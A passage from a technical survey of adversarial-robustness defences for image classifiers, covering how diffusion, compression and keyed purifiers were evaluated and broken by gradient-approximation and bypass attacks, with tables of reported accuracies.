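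A diffusion purifier removes some changes to an image and keeps others, depending on whether they fit the patterns in its training images. Its Jacobian contains this information, so an attacker who replaces the Jacobian with the identity loses it.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, from July 2026, gives a related explanation by comparing purifiers' outputs on a clean image. Blurring filters and JPEG compression leave most of the image as it was, so the identity is a fair approximation. Diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even when there is no attack to remove. These changes depend on the image's content, so the attacker has no simple rule to use in place of the identity. The distance between input and output would not by itself stop an attacker who knew how the pixels moved, as with the filter that swapped two pixels.

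The paper's attack figures support the point about diffusion better than the point about JPEG. Every attack was computed on a small diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then tested on other purifiers. With identity gradients, the attack fooled the classifier behind DiffPure on 15.8% of images and the one behind JPEG on 54.2%. With the small purifier's real gradients, the figures rose to 63.6% and 82.2%. Identity gradients were therefore a poor substitute for the small purifier's real gradients, but the comparison didn't include an attack computed directly on JPEG with identity gradients.

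### The adjoint method

DiffPure's designers did not rely on the identity. They treated denoising as the solution of a differential equation, which lets an attacker use the adjoint method. In the simplest case, without random noise, the image follows $dx/dt = F(x, t)$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image at time $t$, written $a(t)$, then follows an equation of its own:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} a(t)$$

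The attacker starts from the classifier's gradient at the purified image and solves this equation back to the start of denoising. The solver recomputes the images it needs along the way, so memory use does not grow with the number of steps. If the purifier adds noise during denoising, the solver must also reproduce the random numbers the purifier used.

The resulting gradient is exact only if the solver is exact. In practice, the solver takes steps of finite size, so the images it recomputes on the way back can differ slightly from those of the forward pass, and the errors add up. The method also needs a continuous process, so it cannot handle purifiers that define denoising as a fixed series of separate steps.

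The clearest measurement of this error comes from SODEF, a defence that solves a differential equation inside the classifier and doesn't use a diffusion model. Like DiffPure, it had faced attacks based on the adjoint method. Lee and Kim ran AutoAttack on it, once with adjoint gradients and once with ordinary back-propagation. Without SODEF, the classifier kept 53.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With SODEF, it kept 57.8% under adjoint gradients but only 49.3% under back-propagation, so the inexact adjoint gradients had concealed that the defence made the classifier less robust.

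### A shorter surrogate process

Ordinary back-propagation through DiffPure needed too much memory, so Lee and Kim computed gradients through a copy with fewer denoising steps. The copy can use the same trained network, because a diffusion model can remove a given amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones. The attacker back-propagates through all of the copy's steps, say five, and tries the resulting image on the real purifier.

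This gradient is also inexact, because it comes from a slightly different purifier. But the copy uses the real network and produces similar images, and because it runs fewer steps, fewer random draws add noise to the gradient. Replacing the defence in both the forward and backward passes failed against PixelDefend but works here, presumably because the classifier still responds to the copy's output much as it would to a purified image.

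Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 using PGD with EOT at a budget of 8/255. DiffPure kept 74.4% accuracy when they used adjoint gradients and 46.8% when they used the surrogate process. The next table compares BPDA with their strongest attack at the same budget.

| Purifier | How it cleans the image | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under direct or surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Diffusion | 81.5% | 46.8% |
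| GDMP | Diffusion, guided by the input image | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | Repeated small steps towards more probable images | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO | A network that predicts clean pixel values from their surroundings | 47.2% | 0.0% |

GDMP's robust accuracy fell by more than 50 points, and DISCO had no robustness left. BPDA had been the strongest attack in the original evaluations of ADP, GDMP and DISCO, so their reported robustness was largely due to BPDA's poor approximation of the purifiers' gradients.

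AutoAttack was weaker than PGD with EOT against both defences. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack and 46.8% under PGD with EOT, while ADP's was 59.5% and 33.5%. Lee and Kim recommend using PGD with EOT rather than AutoAttack, back-propagating through the complete defence where memory allows and using the surrogate process where it doesn't.

### Storing checkpoints instead of the whole computation

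Kang and colleagues found a way to fit the full purifier into memory. Their method, a form of gradient checkpointing, works as follows:

1. Run the purifier forward and save only the image after each step.
2. Take the classifier's gradient at the purified image.
3. Load the image that went into the last denoising step, run that one step again, and keep its intermediate values this time.
4. Multiply the gradient by that step's Jacobian and delete the intermediate values.
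5. Repeat for the step before it, and continue back to the original image.

A saved CIFAR-10 image takes about 12 kilobytes, so 100 of them need little more than a megabyte. Only one step's intermediate values are in memory at a time. The method requires roughly one extra forward pass. Kang and colleagues report that it cuts memory use by more than a factor of ten. It also works on purifiers with separate steps.

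Unlike the other options, this one introduces no approximation if the code is correct. When the attacker reruns a step, the rerun must use the same random numbers as the original run. If it uses new ones, the gradient won't match the purification that actually ran.

DiffAttack also changes the loss, to deal with gradients that might vanish on the long way back from the classifier. Alongside the usual classification loss, the attacker maximises

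$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{dev}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\alpha(t)\, \mathbb{E}\left[d(x_t, x'_t)\right]\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps of adding noise, $x'_t$ is the image at the same noise level on the way back, $d$ is a distance and $\alpha(t)$ is a weight. A large value means that the purifier is failing to retrace its path. Because the loss looks at points throughout the purification, some of its gradients have only a short way to travel. Spreading these points evenly worked better than using only the first or last steps.

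Compared with earlier attacks, DiffAttack lowered robust accuracy by more than 20 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and by more than 10 points on ImageNet at 4/255. It reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.9%, almost the same as the 46.8% Lee and Kim reached with an ordinary classification loss. This suggests that better gradients mattered more than the new loss. We can't tell from this comparison whether depth makes gradients vanish, because Lee and Kim's surrogate was short. But Du and colleagues' full-gradient attack later beat DiffAttack, so the gradient through a long purifier is evidently usable.

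*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) attributes much of the remaining robustness to two faults in earlier evaluations. Their gradients were inaccurate, because the code did not faithfully differentiate the purifier used in the forward pass. They also purified each attacked image only once, although an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. The paper supplies corrected gradient code, and argues that a gradient attack on the whole system in effect attacks the diffusion model, making the purifier itself produce an image that the classifier gets wrong. The purifier's training on natural images therefore gives no protection.

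### CLIPure's disconnected gradient

Inaccurate gradient code can be as simple as one missing option. Some newer purifiers clean an image by running gradient descent on it, using a guidance loss $L_{\mathrm{guide}}$ that is low for typical images. One purification step and its Jacobian are

$$z_{k+1} = z_k - \eta \nabla L_{\mathrm{guide}}(z_k), \qquad \frac{\partial z_{k+1}}{\partial z_k} = I - \eta \nabla^2 L_{\mathrm{guide}}(z_k)$$

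The step contains a gradient, so its Jacobian contains second derivatives. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, keeps what it needs to compute these only if the programmer sets `create_graph=True`. Otherwise it treats the inner gradient as a constant, and the second-derivative term disappears. If $\eta$ times the second derivative is 1.5 for a single pixel, the true derivative of the step is −0.5, but the attack uses 1 and pushes the pixel the wrong way.

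Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with *CLIPure* and described it in a later revision of the paper. Their defence protects CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors and assigns an image to the class whose caption vector is closest in direction to the image's. CLIPure purifies the image's vector instead of its pixels, in ten steps. One version, CLIPure-Cos, moves the vector towards that of "a photo of a", a caption with no class name. The other, CLIPure-Diff, uses a diffusion model trained on CLIP vectors.

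On CIFAR-10 with perturbations up to 8/255, CLIPure-Cos originally scored 91.1% robust accuracy and CLIPure-Diff scored 88.0%, against 71.7% for the best earlier purifier in the comparison. Zhang and colleagues had used only the gradient-based parts of AutoAttack. When they added Square Attack, CLIPure-Cos fell to between 3% and 4%. CLIPure-Diff still scored 74.6% under Square Attack, but a corrected BPDA test reduced it to 0.1%. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, repeated the AutoAttack test with the second derivatives included and measured 0.0% for both versions.

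In the original results, CLIPure-Diff scored higher on a dataset of car photographs at a budget of 4/255 (66.3%) than at 2/255 (65.9%), which was a warning sign because a larger budget should help the attacker. Zhang and colleagues first attributed this to randomness, but now blame the disconnected gradient. They note that Square Attack would have exposed the problem.

They also found that CLIPure-Cos had kept its accuracy on clean images because its purifier did very little to them. The gradient of the similarity between two directions is always at right angles to the vector being moved, and the purifier took very large steps. One step swung the vector far from its original direction, and the next swung it most of the way back, so after ten steps it pointed almost where it had started.

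The revised paper is inconsistent about CLIPure-Diff. The appendix that reports the 0.1% ends by calling this version "exceedingly robust", and a table still lists the old BPDA result of 94.6%. CLIPure-Diff's score under Square Attack shows some resistance to one black-box method, but it has no white-box robustness.

### Purifiers built from image compression

Compression can also serve as a purifier, since it discards details that people barely notice, which may include an adversarial change. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested several learned compression models, in which one neural network compresses the image and another reconstructs it. Some of these models are designed for realism, meaning they fill in plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, where compression has removed the original.

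The table shows accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier under ten steps of PGD at a budget of 4/255. The attacks differ only in how they get a gradient through the compression. The attack in the last column uses BPDA with a U-Net (a type of image-processing network) trained to imitate the compression model.

| Compression model | No attack | Model's own gradients | Identity | U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
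| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 78.8% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| HiFiC (realistic) | 61.5% | 11.8% | 44.7% | 24.0% |
| ELIC | 60.0% | 16.4% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 16.3% | 39.4% | 29.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 35.9% | 56.4% | 47.6% |
| JPEG | 70.3% | 8.7% | 18.7% | 5.2% |

Hyperprior has almost no robustness against the U-Net, although it looks invulnerable to an attacker who uses Hyperprior's own gradients. Attacking the bare classifier and sending the result through Hyperprior also worked better than the white-box attack, leaving 48.8% accuracy. Räber and colleagues confirmed the gradient masking by replacing Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers. After 400 steps, accuracy was 78.9% with the real gradient and 79.2% with the random one, so the real gradient barely helped the attack.

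For HiFiC, ELIC and CRDR the order was reversed, and the model's own gradients gave the strongest attack. An evaluator who tried only one of these methods would have badly misjudged at least one model. JPEG has no useful gradient, so Räber and colleagues used a smooth version of it. The identity worked fairly well on JPEG, in line with the July 2026 explanation, but both other methods were stronger.

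Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes a purifier harder to attack and does not merely mask its gradients. Their best evidence is CRDR, a single model with an adjustable level of realism. Ten attack steps were too few, but even after 400 steps with perturbations of up to 4/255, accuracy was 19.2% at high realism and 7.7% at low realism. The high-realism figure had been 20.8% after 100 steps, so accuracy had nearly levelled off. At 16/255, accuracy fell to about 1%, so the gradients did lead to adversarial examples.

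That is reasonable evidence against complete masking, but it does not rule out a partial effect. Around an attacked image, the loss varied about six times as much with CRDR as with the bare classifier, at both levels of realism. At 16/255, the U-Net sometimes gave a stronger attack than CRDR's own gradients, which suggests those gradients were not always reliable. The remaining robustness is also modest, since 19.2% is less than a third of the model's accuracy on clean images.

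### Recent purifiers that report surviving these attacks

A purifier with fewer steps is easier to test properly. Nguyen and colleagues' defence, NADD, adds more noise than DiffPure but corrects the image at each step to keep it at a controlled distance from the input. It needs 29 denoising steps on ImageNet, few enough for an attacker to back-propagate through all of them. Nguyen and colleagues report 44.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, which they call a record, and about one second of computation per image. This figure may be too high, because Lee and Kim found AutoAttack much weaker than PGD with EOT on the two purifiers where they compared the attacks.

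Lee and Kim themselves had proposed the purifier with the previous record. It runs a diffusion model several times with gradually increasing noise. Räber and colleagues object that Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had broken DiffPure, not one built for the new defence. In their own small test at 8/255, Räber and colleagues reduced its accuracy to about 20%.

TARO, from Wesego and Rooshenas, is an optimisation-based purifier like CLIPure, but it works on pixels. In each step, the simplest version, TARO-2, adds two different amounts of noise to the image and removes them with the same diffusion model. The lightly noised copy gives a detailed estimate of the clean image, $u_f$, which may preserve part of the attack. The heavily noised copy gives a smoother estimate, $u_c$, which may lose content. TARO-2 moves the image towards the target

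$$u_\gamma = u_c + \gamma(u_f - u_c)$$

With $\gamma = 1.5$, the best setting against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the target goes beyond the detailed estimate and so exaggerates the difference between the two. A second version, TARO-2-AA, adds a model trained on adversarial changes. The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 in the first three rows.

| Attack | How it gets its gradients | TARO-2 | TARO-2-AA |
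|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with EOT, 20 steps | Approximates the whole purification by one step | 88.3% | 86.9% |
| BPDA with EOT, 50 steps | Uses a stand-in | 88.9% | 92.5% |
| AutoAttack with EOT, 128 images | Differentiates through every step | 71.1% | 87.5% |
| DiffBreak's low-frequency attack, 64 images | Attacks the purifier and classifier together | – | 90.1% |

The main result, 88.3%, was measured using an approximate gradient. When Wesego and Rooshenas differentiated through every step, TARO-2 scored 71%, about 17 points lower. Part of that difference may come from the change of attack and the small sample of 128 images, which gives a margin of error of about eight points either way. The 71% figure is still more informative, because the gradient was computed through the defence as it actually runs.

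TARO-2-AA was much more robust in the same test, and it also withstood DiffBreak's attack, which reduced a DiffPure-style purifier to 0.0%. That attack makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits them by how different the image looks, so its scores can't be compared with those at 8/255.

Wesego and Rooshenas also checked for the kind of mistake that broke CLIPure. TARO treats its target as a constant when it updates the image, which could hide part of the gradient from an attacker. When the researchers stopped treating the target as a constant, TARO-2's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 86.5%. But they used the 20-step PGD attack, whose one-step approximation would miss most of what happens over the full purification.

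All of these figures come from TARO's own designers. The test Lee and Kim recommend would be harder, because it uses 200 steps of PGD, 20 draws per step and gradients through the whole purification. It would also need several hundred images, since the strictest TARO results so far come from 128.

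## Testing a defence that depends on a secret key

An attacker can run a diffusion purifier forward on their own machine, no matter how much memory it takes to compute the gradient. Designers of keyed defences try to stop attackers from running the defence themselves. The defender chooses a secret number, the key, which determines how the model transforms every image before classifying it, and trains the classifier on images transformed with that key. The algorithm, the training data and even the classifier's weights can be public. An attacker who has all of these but not the key is called a restricted white-box attacker.

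The key is the same for every image, unlike the random numbers in a randomised defence. The attacker therefore has to fool only one version of the model and can gather evidence about that version over time.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The idea comes from cryptography, where designers follow Kerckhoffs's principle. In the modern form given in *CIPHR* (2026), a paper on protecting chip designs, a system should be secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Hiding the method can still slow an attacker down, as *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) points out, but under the principle, it should not be the main protection. A defender can replace a leaked key, though for a keyed classifier this means retraining the model.

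MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, write that keyed defences follow this principle because the method is public and only the key is secret. That is a fair description, but the principle only limits what a defender may keep secret and does not guarantee that a secret key is enough.

A large number of possible keys does not show that a defence is secure. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has about $4 \times 10^{26}$ keys, yet people solve such ciphers by counting how often each letter appears. *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network* argues that an attacker cannot break its defence because there are so many possible keys. The defence assigns each class a secret string of bits and rejects images whose output matches none of these strings.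 It detected at least 94% of adversarial examples on MNIST, but the paper computed all of them on the original network, which had no key.

### Block-wise pixel shuffling

*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposed one of the first keyed transformations for images. It recommended a transformation that does not depend on the training data, so that an attacker cannot learn the transformation from that data, and conceded that keeping a key secret may not be trivial. The defence rearranged all of an image's pixels, which destroyed most of the spatial structure that a classifier relies on. In a later comparison, classifiers using this defence had an accuracy on unattacked images of 65.2% on CIFAR-10 and 10.0% on ImageNet.

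That comparison comes from AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, who kept most of the structure by shuffling only within small blocks:

1. Divide the image into blocks of $M$ by $M$ pixels, each containing $3M^2$ colour values.
2. Use the key to start a random-number generator, and draw one permutation of those values.
3. Rearrange every block with that same permutation, leaving the blocks themselves in place.
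4. Classify the result with a network trained on images shuffled in the same way.

With $M = 4$, a block has 48 values, which can be arranged in $48!$ or about $10^{61}$ ways. But if the key is a 64-bit number, the generator can produce at most about $2 \times 10^{19}$ of these arrangements. The keyed model classified 91.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 95.5% for an ordinary model. On ImageNet the figures were 72.4% and 73.7%.

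AprilPyone and Kiya tried two other transformations, each of which changes a secretly chosen half of the values in each block. Bit flipping inverts the brightness of those values, and FFX encryption replaces them with encrypted numbers.

### Why the identity stand-in fails

AprilPyone and Kiya argued that attackers can approximate the gradients of most defences because the transformed image is similar to the original. Shuffling a block makes it look unlike the original, so the identity function is a poor approximation of the transformation.

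The earlier filter that swapped two pixels had the same problem. If the key swaps the pixels and the classifier's weights are (3, −2), the score is $3x_2 - 2x_1$ and the true gradient is (−2, 3). The identity stand-in gives (3, −2), which has the wrong sign for both pixels, so the step lowers the score instead of raising it.

An attacker who has the key can compute the gradient exactly, without a stand-in, because the shuffle multiplies the block by a permutation matrix $P$, which has a single 1 in each row and column. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the gradient is $P^{\top}w$.

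An attacker without the key could average the gradients over all possible keys. The example has two, one that swaps the pixels and one that does not, and their gradients are (−2, 3) and (3, −2), with a mean of (0.5, 0.5). Raising both pixels by 0.03 raises the score by 0.03 whichever key is right, a fifth of the 0.15 that an attacker with the key achieves. For a linear classifier and a block of 48 values, averaging over every permutation gives each value the same gradient, the mean of the 48 weights. The attacker can then only brighten or darken the whole block.

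Averaging an attack over random draws suits a defence that makes a new draw for each image, because the attack has to work on most draws. A fixed key stays the same for every image, so an attacker might learn it. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes an attacker who knows everything about a detector except a fixed string of secret bits, and who treats those bits as random draws from a mixture of biased coins. Averaging over guesses drawn this way cannot measure how hard the bits are to learn.

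### The attacks its designers tried

AprilPyone and Kiya gave their attacker the classifier's weights but not the key, and tried six attacks designed to work without it. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images that each attack caused the classifier to mislabel, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and $M = 4$.

| Attack | Pixel shuffling | Bit flipping | FFX encryption |
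|---|---|---|---|
| Random keys, checked on one image | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Random keys, checked on a batch of images | 4.5 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Improving a guessed key step by step | 3.7 | 77.8 | 3.3 |
| Attacking the transformed image, then undoing the transformation | 3.9 | 78.2 | – |
| Averaging gradients over 30 keys | 1.7 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| Examples from a substitute trained with another key | 5.1 | 1.5 | 6.4 |

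The first attack was very weak because it stopped as soon as the model labelled one image correctly with a guessed key. With ten classes, many wrong keys will produce a correct label by chance.

The third attack starts from a random key, swaps two of its entries, and keeps the swap if the classifier becomes more accurate on a batch of 128 images. It broke bit flipping, presumably because each correct entry makes the classifier a little more accurate, so the attacker can tell a better guess from a worse one. Ciphers have to meet a stricter standard, which *CIPHR* calls indistinguishability, under which an attacker should be unable to tell two keys or messages apart with a probability much better than one half. The attack did not break shuffling, but that shows only that swapping entries one pair at a time did not find the key.

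AprilPyone and Kiya had used the fourth attack with random keys in *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020), where they called it "BPDA-like". With a wrong key, the attack puts the changes back in the wrong places.

The evaluation also included black-box attacks, including SPSA, which fooled the model on at most 5% of images protected by shuffling with $M = 4$. But the attacker had to submit a guessed key with each query, and so never saw how the model responds when the key is right. These results don't apply to a service that applies the correct key to every user's queries.

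### LINAC

Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, designed a keyed transformation that is much harder to imitate than a shuffle. Their defence is called Lossy Implicit Network Activation Coding, or LINAC. It uses an implicit neural representation, a small network that takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so that the network's weights encode one picture. For a CIFAR-10 image, it works as follows:

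1. Start a random-number generator from a secret 64-bit key, and use it to draw the starting weights of a network with five hidden layers of 256 units each.
2. Train this network on the one image, going through its 1,024 pixels ten times in batches of 32. The key also determines the order of the pixels. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi, x) = \sum_{p} \left\|\Phi_\phi(p) - x(p)\right\|_2^2$$

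where $p$ is a pixel position, $x(p)$ is its true colour, and $\Phi_\phi(p)$ is the colour that the network with weights $\phi$ predicts.

3. Feed each pixel's coordinates to the trained network, and record the 256 activations in its middle hidden layer.
4. Replace the pixel's three colour values with those 256 numbers, and pass the result to the classifier.

Training stops after 320 steps, when the network reproduces the image only roughly, so the transformation loses detail. The transformation draws no new random numbers, so the same image and key always give the same result. The classifier that follows it is a large ordinary network with no adversarial training, and it reached 93.08% accuracy on clean images. The transformation takes about as much computation as the classifier.

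BPDA requires the attacker to run the defence forward, which is impossible without the key. The attacker cannot train a neural network to imitate the transformation either, because they have no examples of its output. Rusu and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot see the defended model's outputs for images of their choice. The attacker can therefore only compute adversarial examples on another model and hope that they transfer to the defended one.

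Rusu and colleagues first tried to guess the key by drawing 100,000 keys at random and measuring the classifier's accuracy with each on 100 test images. The mean accuracy was about 30% and the best key reached 57%. The best score probably overstates that key's true accuracy, because it is the highest of 100,000 estimates, each with a standard error of about five points. The search covered only about one key in $2 \times 10^{14}$. The mean is well above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, so a wrong key preserves some of the information that the classifier uses.

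They then trained ten complete LINAC models, each with one of the best guessed keys, and transferred adversarial examples from them. Ten more source models used the small network's output layer instead of its middle layer. In these models, the transformation returns an approximate copy of the image, so BPDA works with the identity function as a reasonable approximation. The remaining source models were an ordinary classifier and two adversarially trained ones.

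### Learning a way around the transformation

Rusu and colleagues also devised a new attack, parametric bypass approximation (PBA), for attackers who have the classifier's weights and training data but cannot run the transformation. The attacker replaces the secret transformation with a small trainable front end $h_\psi$, keeps the defended classifier $f_{\hat\theta}$ frozen, and trains the front end on the original classification task:

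$$\psi^* = \arg\min_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x, y \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[L\left(f_{\hat\theta}(h_\psi(x)), y\right)\right]$$

Here $\psi$ is the front end's weights, $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, and $L$ is the classification loss. The attacker runs PGD or another attack on the bypass classifier $f_{\hat\theta}(h_{\psi^*}(x))$ and then tries the resulting images on the real model. Unlike BPDA, this method replaces the defence in the forward pass as well as the backward pass.

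In the two-pixel example, the attacker knows the frozen score $3a - 2b$ but not how the defence produces $a$ and $b$ from the pixels. Training pushes the front end towards values of $a$ and $b$ that give the right labels. One solution is the swap itself, $a = x_2$ and $b = x_1$, and another is $a = x_2 - \tfrac{2}{3}x_1$ and $b = 0$. Both give the score $3x_2 - 2x_1$ and the correct gradient (−2, 3), so the attacker can succeed without finding the key.

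For block-wise shuffling, Rusu and colleagues used a single linear layer as the front end, which can reproduce any permutation of the 48 values exactly. Robust accuracy fell to 0% for $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255 and for $\ell_2$ changes of up to 0.5. Transfer attacks from ordinary and adversarially trained models had left it at 21% for $\ell_\infty$ and 69% for $\ell_2$, so an evaluator who used only transfer attacks would have thought the defence quite robust in the $\ell_2$ norm.

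For LINAC, the front end was one convolutional layer with about 7,000 weights. It computed 256 numbers for each pixel from the surrounding 3 by 3 pixels. The next table gives LINAC's accuracy on CIFAR-10. An image counts as robust only if every attack in the row failed.

| Where the attacker computed the examples | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 81.91% | 86.06% |
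| Ten LINAC models with guessed keys | 75.64% | 83.48% |
| Adversarially trained classifier ($\ell_\infty$) | 54.97% | 79.42% |
| Ten models that use approximate copies of the image, with BPDA | 51.17% | 71.89% |
| Adversarially trained classifier ($\ell_2$) | 39.20% | 71.92% |
| All 23 models above | 37.04% | 68.41% |
| Bypass classifier (PBA) | 35.32% | 61.23% |

PBA was the strongest attack in both norms, and it needed one small front end instead of 23 complete models. Rusu and colleagues do not report what share of images survived both PBA and the attacks that used the other 23 models. That share could be well below 35.32%, since different attacks often succeed on different images.

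Rusu and colleagues state that they do not claim the defended classifier is robust. All of these attacks assume that the key is secret, so they do not measure white-box robustness. Anyone can run the white-box test, because the researchers released the model's weights and printed its key in the paper.

### Right labels, wrong boundaries

The bypass classifier had 95.35% accuracy on clean test images and 0% under PGD, but LINAC still classified many of the PGD images correctly.

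Training the front end only requires the right label on real images and doesn't determine how the classifier behaves between them. Take single-pixel images whose values are at most 0.3 in one class and at least 0.7 in the other. If the real model changes its answer at 0.4 and the bypass classifier at 0.6, both label every real image correctly. An attacker who can change the pixel by up to 0.15 can lower it from 0.70 to 0.55, which fools only the bypass classifier, or raise it from 0.30 to 0.45, which fools only the real model. An evaluator should therefore try every attacked image on the real model, including those that failed on the bypass. With thousands of pixels, the direction to the nearest boundary can also differ between the two models.

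The accuracy figures suggest that something like this happened. The bypass classifier was two percentage points more accurate than LINAC, whereas a faithful copy would have made the same mistakes. The front end had apparently learned a different way to produce inputs that the frozen classifier could label easily, without the loss of detail that LINAC causes. Rusu and colleagues plotted the decision boundaries around five test images and found that LINAC's were more complicated and the bypass classifier's much smoother. Some of the bypass boundaries were closer to the image than LINAC's, and others were further away.

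A larger front end might imitate the transformation better, but it could also end up less like it, since the loss rewards only correct labels. One linear layer was enough for shuffling because it can represent a shuffle, but it cannot represent 320 steps of training.

Part of LINAC's resistance may come from the image detail it loses rather than the key. Rusu and colleagues varied the number of passes through the pixels and attacked each version with PGD examples from the adversarially trained $\ell_2$ model. Increasing the passes from 5 to 50 raised clean accuracy from 85.7% to 95.9% and lowered accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attack from 49.0% to 35.9%. But accuracy under $\ell_2$ attack rose from 70.7% to 78.1%, so loss of detail cannot be the whole explanation.

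### What fitting a network hides without a key

Fitting a network to every image obstructs gradients even when nothing is secret. Shor, Fetaya and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers*, studied classifiers that read the weights of the fitted network. These classifiers resisted white-box gradient attacks better than ordinary ones, without a key or adversarial training. The researchers attribute this to gradient obfuscation in the fitting process and report that the resistance has limits under gradient-free attacks. They also suggest that the small fitted network learns the broad structure of an image first and never fits much of the fine adversarial pattern.

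So even if LINAC resisted an attacker with the key, masked gradients could still be the reason. Shor and colleagues' attacks can test this. The most thorough one differentiates through every fitting step. One that needs less computation starts from weights already fitted to the clean image and differentiates through only a few more steps. Another runs the whole fitting process but cuts the gradient into short segments.

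No one appears to have published an attack on LINAC since the original paper. The closest work is *Adversarial Robustness of Implicit Neural Representation-Based Classifiers* (2026), in which Kim, Lee and colleagues attacked five classifiers that take as input the weights of a network fitted to the image. The fitting takes about 5,000 steps, and in their main setting the attacker does not know the starting weights, which the key determines in LINAC. They trained a surrogate network to predict the fitted weights directly from the image and ran PGD through it.

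One version of the surrogate also learned to match slopes. Kim and colleagues nudged the fitted weights by $\Delta\theta$, recorded the resulting change $\Delta x$ in the picture, and added this term to the surrogate's training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{der}} = \left\|\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial x}\,\Delta x - \Delta\theta\right\|^2$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the surrogate's prediction. Giving this term more weight consistently made the attacks stronger while clean accuracy stayed the same. PBA has no such term, because its attacker never sees the real transformation's output.

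When the surrogate replaced the fitting, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.5% or less for all five classifiers, and Kim and colleagues conclude that such classifiers are not robust. But when they fitted networks to the attacked images using the correct starting weights, much of the accuracy returned. The five classifiers scored 33% to 51% on attacked images, compared with 37% to 58% on clean ones. On MNIST, accuracy fell further, to between 22% and 74%. The near-zero figures are for the attacker's copy, as with LINAC's bypass classifier, so they do not show that the real classifiers are equally weak. The real classifiers may still not be robust, because an attack using a more faithful surrogate might lower their accuracy further.

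### Shuffling after the bypass attack

Researchers have kept building on block-wise shuffling since Rusu and colleagues broke it. MaungMaung and colleagues propose giving every phone or car its own key, so that adversarial examples made on one device don't work on others. They took a vision transformer trained on ordinary images and retrained it on shuffled ones, either by adjusting all 87 million weights or by using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains about 1.4 million added ones. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255.

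| Model | No attack | Examples from the public pre-trained model | Examples from a substitute with a guessed key |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights retrained, blocks of 4 by 4 | 83.4% | 78.8% | 81.5% |
| LoRA, blocks of 4 by 4 | 81.1% | 78.4% | 51.6% |
| LoRA, blocks of 16 by 16 | 79.7% | 79.0% | 0.7% |

The LoRA model with the largest blocks has by far the most possible keys, yet a substitute trained with the wrong key broke it almost completely. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that LoRA did not fully adapt the model's first layer to the shuffling. If so, models with different keys would stay very similar, and the attacker would hardly need the right key.

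Retraining all the weights avoided this, but the guessed-key attack was weaker there than the attack that ignored the defence. An attacker who knows more should not do worse, so 81.5% probably reflects a poor attack. MaungMaung and colleagues cite the LINAC paper but did not run PBA, which requires the retrained weights. Their attacker does not have those weights, so they assume that the weights are secret as well as the key, which is a strong assumption for a model that runs on a customer's phone.

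An attacker who can query the correctly keyed model doesn't need its weights. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Iijima, Shiota and Kiya, 2024) tested a shuffled vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The model kept 93.78% accuracy under APGD-CE without the key. Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs, reduced accuracy to 0.43% by finding small changes that APGD-CE had missed.

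As a remedy, Iijima and colleagues train four models with different keys and, for each query, average the outputs of either three or all four of them, chosen at random. Accuracy under Square Attack rose to 76.50%. Without the random choice, an ensemble of four scored only 1.54%, so nearly all of the gain came from randomness, not the keys. Randomness disrupts Square Attack here as it did with QShield-Net. But there are only five combinations of models, and on average a random selection gives the same output as the full ensemble. Iijima and colleagues do not report testing an attacker who submits each image several times and averages the answers. Such an attacker would be attacking something close to the ensemble that scored 1.54%.

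The random ensemble's accuracy under APGD-CE fell from 98.22% with no leaked keys to 95.65% with one, 27.86% with two and 0.26% with all four. The last figure is the closest to a white-box result, so the ensemble's robustness depended entirely on secrecy. Iijima and colleagues compare the 76.29% it scored under all of AutoAttack with the results of adversarially trained models, which is misleading because those models keep nothing secret.

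### Robustness from computational hardness

Designers of keyed defences often cite a theoretical result from Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, to support their approach. Most proofs of robustness show that no adversarial example exists within the budget. Garg, Jha and colleagues asked whether a defence could instead rely on adversarial examples being too hard to find, just as a cipher is secure because nobody has time to try every key.

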